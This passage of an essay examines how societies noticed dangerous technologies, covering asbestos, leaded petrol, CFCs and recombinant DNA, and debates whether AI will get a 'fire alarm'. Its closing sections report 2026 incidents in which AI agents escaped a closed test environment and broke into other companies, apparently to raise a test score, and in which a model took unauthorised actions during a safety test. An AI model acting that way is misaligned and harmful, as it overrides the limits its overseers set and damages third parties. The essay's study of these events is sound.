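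Another weakness is that the framework can describe almost any outcome after the fact, because a big reaction counts as amplification and a small one as attenuation. The 1988 paper that proposed the framework did not claim to offer a fully developed theory, and it left open whether public responses could be predicted. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still called it a conceptual framework.

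More recent experiments have examined how descriptions of risks change as people pass them on, as they often do on social media. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and had each person write a message for the next in a chain. The messages became more negative the further they travelled, especially when the topic was one people dread. Showing participants the original information again did little to correct this. The 1988 framework already treated every recipient as a station, but social media let an ordinary person reach thousands of others at once, show everyone how many people have reacted, and use software to choose which posts people see. The experiment's chains of single messages had none of these features, so it shows how distortion can start but not how far it would go online.

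Alarm depends heavily on features of a hazard other than its size, so it can be too high or too low. This makes people's calm better evidence of safety for some hazards than for others. Many people who live near a reactor would protest at even a small leak, so if they know how it is running, their calm is good evidence that it has not leaked. But neighbours on a street with high radon levels are likely to be just as calm as those on a street with none, so their calm is poor evidence that radon levels are low.

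## How well has society detected dangerous technologies before?

For older technologies, we know both who raised the alarm and whether the harm came. The European Environment Agency, which advises the EU, has published two collections of such histories. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, contains 14 case studies, mostly of chemicals, drugs and pollutants, and examines when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it and what the consequences were. The agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds more cases, including leaded petrol. Neither has a chapter on recombinant DNA, where scientists raised the alarm about their own work.

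### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Large-scale mining had begun less than twenty years earlier. A government medical inspector looked at the dust under a microscope and saw sharp, glass-like particles. Deane's account appeared in the chief inspector's annual report, which politicians and officials read. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, nobody refuted it or acted on it.

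The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said that of the ten people in his workroom when he started, he was the only one still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906, adding that factories were now said to be taking more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to insure asbestos workers, a sign of alarm visible mainly to people trying to buy a policy.

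The first health study of asbestos workers came 32 years after Deane's report. Two government inspectors examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66% of those who had worked for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the inspectors saw only people still well enough to work. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years.

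The absence of the sick also misled people inside the factories. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, overlooking those whom asbestos had killed. Deane had warned about this mistake in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has a few old workers who seem to thrive on it.

The long delay between exposure and disease gave managers a better argument. Asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to cause lung cancer, and about 40 to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale, after the company's directors had tried to suppress the finding. But those workers had started in dustier conditions, and too few people had worked long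 enough in the newer conditions for Doll to judge whether they were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In any given year, managers could say that the air was cleaner than when the people now dying had been exposed, and nobody could prove that it was still dangerous until another 20 to 40 years had passed.

In 1960, doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease, but Britain did not ban the last forms of it until 1999. Much of the progress in between came from public pressure. In 1982, Yorkshire Television broadcast a film about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. The government responded by carrying out recommendations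 that an official inquiry had made three years earlier. The epidemiologist Richard Doll was among those who criticised the film as unscientific and emotional.

Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would eventually kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people.

### Leaded petrol

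Before General Motors sold any leaded petrol, it learned that the fuel might be dangerous. The company had chosen a compound called tetraethyl lead as an additive to stop its new engine from knocking. In 1922, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets, and the surgeon general asked the company whether it had considered this. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote the reply of Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist. He wrote that General Motors had given the matter "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably contain no detectable lead.

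The danger to factory workers became public in October 1924, when five men at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another and another 35 showed severe symptoms. Newspapers printed pictures of workers in straitjackets, and New York State banned leaded gasoline. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal tests that found no risk to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, had the right to approve drafts. Ethyl also kept the word "lead" out of its name and its advertising. The risk was therefore played down in part deliberately.

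In May 1925, the surgeon general met with scientists and manufacturers in Washington for less than seven hours to discuss leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for any poisonings to come to light. His inference from the lack of known cases was a bad one, because slow poisoning would have produced few recognisable cases by then.

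Hayhurst did not entirely believe it himself. A week earlier he had written privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using lead, but that he feared human progress could not continue under such restrictions. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Few people knew this, so anyone at the meeting who judged the danger by how many experts seemed calm would have included him.

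A committee then studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that harm might still appear after longer exposure and urged the Public Health Service to continue the research, but the service never did. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. In 1936, the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as a danger to health.

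Lead almost disappeared as a public issue for 35 years after the committee reported. That calm provided almost no evidence of safety, because no independent scientist was testing the fuel. The companies' records were also out of public view, and *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* reports that public archives held almost none of the original documents until 1991. Midgley had told engineers in 1921 that alcohol also prevented knocking, but four years later he and his superior insisted that lead was the only material available.

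Much of the reassurance about leaded gasoline came from the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was funded by lead and car companies. Kehoe found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers, and concluded that it was natural and harmless. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes Kehoe's main opponent, Patterson, a geochemist who came to the subject from measuring the age of the Earth. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than people did before the industrial revolution.

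The US government began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, about 50 years after the first warning. It acted partly to protect health and partly because, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly once the lead was gone.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and not poisonous. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any damage. According to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, European governments agreed on voluntary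 limits in 1979, and 20 countries signed a framework treaty in March 1985.

In May 1985, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as suspect. In September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs. They accepted a complete phase-out soon afterwards.

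People disagree about how well the world responded to the 1974 warning about CFCs. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the environmental policy institute IGSD, describes an immediate global response. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". A national ban came four years after the theoretical paper, which was very fast compared with asbestos. But most uses of CFCs continued for another decade, and it was lucky that industry had chosen compounds of chlorine rather than bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that similar bromine compounds would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s.

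### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned a recombinant DNA experiment, which combines genes from different organisms. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

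By June 1973 new methods had made such work much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible dangers. *Science* printed their letter that September. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

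In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with journalists in the room. They agreed to replace a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety precautions that became stricter as the suspected risk rose. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

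Researchers then tested the danger directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. In results published in 1979, the virus hardly ever infected the mice. The institutes relaxed their rules in steps from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this kind of laboratory work. Decades of experiments under the looser rules suggest that most of it was never very dangerous, although the strict rules could explain the early safety record.

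### From private knowledge to public alarm

| Technology | First warning | Who could see it | Main restrictions | Years after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | Readers of factory inspectors' reports | UK dust rules, 1931; UK ban, 1999 | 33; 101 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Health officials and the maker; the public from 1924 | US phase-out from the 1970s | About 50 |
| CFCs | 1974 | Readers of *Nature*, then the public | US spray-can ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4; 13 |
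| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | Biologists; the public from 1973 | Voluntary pause, 1974; US rules, 1976 | 3; 5 |

All of these warnings soon became public. With asbestos and lead, nearly all the delay came afterward, because officials either did not investigate or left it to the companies. Public calm in 1910 or 1940 was therefore not evidence that nobody had noticed a danger, or that somebody had investigated and found none.

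It probably mattered who gave the warning and who controlled the evidence. Deane had no medical training, and most of the early victims of asbestos were factory workers. When Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, wanted to study workers at an asbestos plant in the 1960s, the company refused him its records, so he had to use a trade union's. Molina and Rowland needed nobody's permission, since they could work from published chemistry. Berg and his colleagues were unusual because they could stop the hazard by agreeing to stop their own experiments.

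Other factors could explain the difference in speed. Both quick responses came in the 1970s, when the environmental movement was strong and the United States had new agencies to deal with pollution. Spray cans were also easier to replace than the lead in petrol. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

Public alarm did not last by itself either. It was intense in 1924, when workers were dying in straitjackets, but it faded after a committee reported, even though lead in the air was about to increase enormously. Most people could not have known that the committee had asked for research that nobody was doing.

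### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a more general obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change or stop it easily, but they cannot yet see what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

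Leaded petrol became harder to ban as its use spread. In 1925, a ban would mainly have hurt three companies. By the mid-1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, and by the 1960s people in the industry had forgotten the alternatives. Acting late on CFCs also has lasting physical effects, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades and keep damaging the ozone layer long after production ends.

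But the delays were less excusable than the dilemma can make them look. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and Henderson predicted in 1925 that the fuel would spread and slowly poison people. Neither he nor Deane could say how many people would die, but they knew enough to justify a long-term study, which would have cost little compared with a ban. The early ignorance lasted for decades partly because nobody funded such a study.

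Collingridge advised relying less on forecasting and preferring decisions that can be reversed with little harm if they prove wrong. The rules on recombinant DNA worked this way. The scientists overestimated the danger, and the main harm from their mistake was a few years of slower research. Unlike the asbestos inspectors, they were dealing with a technology that few people yet depended on, and they could get an answer within months from an experiment with bacteria and mice, while a cancer study could take forty years.

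### Warnings that came to nothing

All 14 cases in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection involve warnings that people failed to heed in time. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable examples. Most contributors had taken part in the events they described. Someone who reads only histories like these could come to believe that ignored warnings are usually right.

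Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog by a professional investor, objects to a similar book about unheeded prophets. The investor ignores most such people because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. Arithmetic supports this objection. The 14 histories would read the same whether their warnings were the correct ones out of 20 or out of 2,000, but a new warning of the same kind would have a 70% chance of being right in the first case and a 0.7% chance in the second.

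For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the 2013 collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88 and compared each with later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

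| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a reluctance to approve food irradiation, and extra corn planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did little damage. The swine flu case had the worst consequences. After one soldier died and eleven others fell ill at an army base in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease and suspended the programme. The epidemic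 never came. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable, since the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919.

They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but their criteria make a false positive very hard to find because it is difficult to prove that a chemical is harmless. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Most mistaken cancer scares would therefore stay among the 32 unsettled cases indefinitely. If all 32 were false alarms, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

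Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the review labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" without showing that they caused harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The list gives this complaint some support, since it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although US food regulators consider it safe.

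Counting only cases where regulators acted is a reasonable way to judge regulation, but it leaves out false alarms that led to no regulation. The MMR scare, for example, led many British parents to refuse a safe vaccine. Hansen and Tickner agree that the evidence does not support a link with autism, but the scare does not count as a false positive because no government restricted the vaccine. The list also omits the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, though there is a good case that they meet both conditions. A low count may also partly reflect how seldom regulators act on uncertain evidence, which gives them few chances to act needlessly.

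The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better sample. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of his book, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed by 1977, and judged them a generation later. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Much of the large difference from Hansen and Tickner's result comes from the criteria. They credit seven of the alleged false alarms on their list to Mazur, and they accepted none of the seven as false alarms.

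Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished valid warnings from false ones at the time. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government agents or campaigners, and more often appeared when other health scares were not already in the news. Among warnings that had already become public controversies, the amount of press coverage did not indicate whether a warning was valid. These are only tendencies, and the one about sources would have counted against Deane, who was a government inspector.

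Even Mazur's sample leaves out warnings that never reached the public, so it cannot show how often a worried engineer or doctor turns out to be right. These collections also cannot be used to calculate the likelihood ratio of silence. That would require counting both the dangerous and the harmless technologies that caused no alarm, and nobody compiles lists of either.

The European Environment Agency's collection *Late lessons from early warnings* may also be missing some dangers because nobody ever found them. It includes DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The cancer appeared about 20 years after the treatment and affected fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters. The researchers noticed the pattern because seven cases turned up at the same Boston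 hospital, where use of DES had been heavy. If the seven patients had gone to different hospitals, doctors might never have made the connection, and DES would not be in the collection.

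## Does AI need a fire alarm, and has it had one?

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He used the term for an event that would make everyone accept that it was time to act, and he thought nothing short of AGI itself would do so. He was responding to people who accepted that AGI might be dangerous but wanted to wait for a clear sign that it was close before acting. Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that people rarely get a fire alarm for any danger and often manage without one.

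### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started from the smoke experiment, in which the presence of others kept students in their seats. People who sit still while smoke comes under a door will leave when an alarm rings. Yet he thought an alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since he could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. If people stayed because they lacked evidence of a fire, smoke should make them more likely to leave than an alarm would. He concluded that an alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge that nobody will look foolish for doing so.

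He therefore argued that people mistake worry about what others will think for doubt about whether there is a fire. He suggested a way to check. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. She should imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, her doubts were not about AGI, because the probability is still 50%.

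This check is less reliable than it looks, because agreement by everyone on Earth would be a reason to trust a figure, and a plan that everybody follows is more likely to work. So she could reasonably feel readier to act in the imagined world even if she had never been embarrassed.

Many people also have substantive reasons for not being alarmed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly agreed about current facts and disagreed about forecasts and causes. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, expected countermeasures to keep up with new threats, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that an existential failure would allow no second chance.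 But podcast guests are willing to state their views in public, so the study cannot show how many other people stay quiet out of embarrassment. Koçak and colleagues also caution that the arguments guests give may not be what persuaded them.

Yudkowsky also argued that better evidence would not arrive in time. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Other researchers would have been even worse placed to judge, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, not what the average scientist knows.

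Yudkowsky picked these examples because the forecasts were wrong, and he granted that many people had said "fifty years" and been right. He argued that both kinds of forecaster had felt the same way. Neither could see how it would be done, and that feeling lasts until shortly before somebody does it. He thought AI researchers were judging the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt, even though work at the edge of a field always feels hard and later researchers will have better tools.

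He also cited a survey, led by Grace, of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky argued that the researchers had no real model of future progress and were saying what sounded respectable. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because the first group had just answered questions about several specific jobs and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them.

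If Yudkowsky was right, people who planned to act "later" would keep putting it off. He had seen this at the research institute he co-founded, where donors who planned to give next year quite often had the same plan a year later. He expected the same of governments and companies. Under what he called the law of continued failure, an institution careless enough to ignore a serious danger will not suddenly become competent when something goes wrong.

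### The two-year question

Yudkowsky described a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. An example is working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90%.

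Both answers seem to have been correct. In 2025, robot makers were still releasing demonstrations of dishwasher work. The second panellist was right by less than a year. The language model GPT-2 scored about 71% on Winograd schemas in early 2019, at or near the end of the two years, and another model reached 90% before the end of 2019.

This supports only part of Yudkowsky's case. The panelists' silence suggests that their confidence about AGI did not come from a detailed picture of the next few years, which would have given them easy answers. But when two of them stopped to think, they made cautious forecasts that held up. Experts may be able to predict more than he allowed if someone asks them about a specific task and a short period.

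### Grace's reply

Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious around others, but doubted that fire alarms solve the problem. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. A woman alone got up to investigate, while a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed where she was. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, many growing nervous, and moved quickly once someone in an official vest told them to go. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals. Two films and a newspaper story are thin evidence, but they show that an alarm doesn't always work.

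That matters for Yudkowsky's theory because common knowledge must hold without exception. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be certain that the others think leaving is respectable, or that they think she thinks so. She may still leave, but for some reason other than common knowledge.

Grace suggested several ways a fire alarm might get people to leave. It may simply wake people who had not noticed the fire. In a student dormitory, anyone who stays inside will have to argue with the university police, so even a student who isn't frightened has a reason to go. Leaving may also be the accepted thing to do, and the noise is unbearable. Finally, an alarm provides impersonal evidence, so someone who gets up can blame the detector instead of asking others to trust that she smells smoke.

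All of these can work a little at a time. A survey of experts or a worrying test result gives a person something to cite, even if it doesn't convince everyone at once. Grace thought people usually respond to ambiguous danger by escalating gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and each watches how the others took the last remark before saying anything stronger. The commuter's story about the haze on the train fits this pattern better than it fits a sudden alarm.

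Grace gave the ozone layer and recombinant DNA as examples of concern that grew without a single trigger. The history mostly supports her, since the first restrictions on both came before anyone had observed harm. But the Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole, and concern about asbestos and leaded petrol took many decades to escalate. These cases show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it will grow fast enough. Grace admitted that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

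She also questioned whether fear of looking frightened is the main problem. Someone who stands up to leave a room is in effect inviting the others to follow, and it is humiliating if nobody does. That would explain why leaving seems easier after saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person", although the remark should make leaving harder for anyone afraid of looking frightened. Once a few people are outside, they have one another's company and care less about what those inside think. In a large society, people who worry about a danger can form a side, and may feel more pressure to be alarmed than to be calm.

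Grace and Yudkowsky agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both take the danger from AI seriously and think that people look calmer in public than their private judgment would justify. Both also advise readers to correct for this themselves instead of waiting for permission, though they disagree about what happens to people who don't make that correction.

Granovetter's thresholds clarify the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky's picture resembles the town where every resident waits for two others to complain, so nobody starts without a push from outside. Grace's resembles a town where thresholds vary, so a few people speak early and each complaint makes the next one easier. Both towns are quiet at first, and although more people gradually speak up in Grace's, they may do so too late.

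### Alarms and warning shots

A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, lets people know what others will accept, and need not contain any evidence about the hazard. People often use the term loosely for any frightening event involving AI, but such an event may instead be a warning shot, which is a limited harmful or near-harmful event that gives people evidence of a larger danger while there is still time to respond.

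A warning shot and a fire alarm can happen separately. If a company's AI system does something dangerous and only the staff find out, they have had a warning shot, but the public has had neither. If a hundred famous scientists announce that they are worried, for reasons they have already published, they give little new evidence but make it much easier for others to say they are worried too.

### What the public statements changed

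In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading company did so. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares this letter with the one that led to the pause in recombinant DNA research, and finds that both were soon used to express much wider political and even spiritual worries. But most of the 2023 signatories, unlike Berg and his colleagues in 1974, did not control the work they wanted to stop.

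Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field, signed it too. Anyone could read the names and know that everyone else could read them, so it became common knowledge that leading experts publicly took the danger seriously, though not that they were right.

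Grace had written that a warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was, because a famous person takes responsibility for the judgment and others can then cite him. The 2023 statement seems to have worked the same way. A campaigner who had once thought governments too irrational to bother with writes in *Today might be my last birthday* that the statement was one of several things that made it much easier to get officials to listen, though this is only one person's impression.

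In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign, and their companies continued their work.

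Yudkowsky's fire alarm requires people to agree both that the danger is close and that a particular response is right. The extinction statement had the companies' support but did not commit them to any specific action. The other two called for specific action but lacked the support of the people who would have had to take it.

### What the mathematical milestones changed

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who both followed the field closely, had thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. The result showed that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, but no company is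 known to have slowed down because of it.

Yudkowsky had explained in 2017 why such results would be inconclusive. When a computer does something impressive, people learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked. When the program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned that a computer could play superb chess without being good at much else. Sceptics could discount the Olympiad in the same way, because its problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours.

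They could hardly discount the next milestone by arguing that the problem had been easy all along. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

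The proof therefore came closer than any earlier result to the undeniable sign that Yudkowsky had ruled out, but it showed ability rather than danger. It harmed nobody, and someone who thinks capable AI will be safe can accept the proof without changing their mind. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model but gave other reasons.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic reported two incidents of its own later that month. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

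*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and built tools that can halt a model when it does something alarming. Over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

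A well-known commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, credited the letter with the pauses. The break-ins are a more likely cause, at least at OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The extinction statement he had signed three years earlier had not had this effect.

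If the larger danger is real, the incidents were a warning shot, but people disagreed about whether it is. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents had been pursuing a higher test score, not a long-term plan. Both companies partly blamed their training environments. An optimist can see a fault that engineers know how to fix, while a pessimist can see agents that were willing to attack strangers for a score. Yudkowsky had predicted that signs of danger would always be arguable, and these were, although nobody disputed that the break-ins had happened.

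Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name, write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. By their account, the public learned of this only in late July, and learned in August that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Outsiders who took June's calm as a good sign were relying on insiders who had not yet disclosed the problem.

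The loudest public alarm began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows 169 million views for his post. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that within days Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries to pace AI development together.

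By the middle of the month, the fear was "going mainstream", according to Siegler (2026) in *AI's "No Fate" Future*. His family kept messaging him about it, and the US president phoned in to a technology conference to calm people down. Some of the social pressure was now to voice alarm rather than stay calm. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) recalls a listener scolding him for not speaking up for ordinary people who were terrified of AI.

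None of this produced agreement. Some people called Coxon's post a marketing ploy, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure after six weeks in the job, although Coxon had spent three years on this kind of research at the two companies. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse drew attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives got rich. It had become common knowledge that many insiders were afraid, and respectable to say that one was afraid too, but people could still think the insiders were mistaken or insincere.

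### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

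This counts against the idea that companies will slow down only after an alarm. Anthropic accepted a delay that Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay is more convincing than a statement because the company gives something up. When Anthropic called in June for a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

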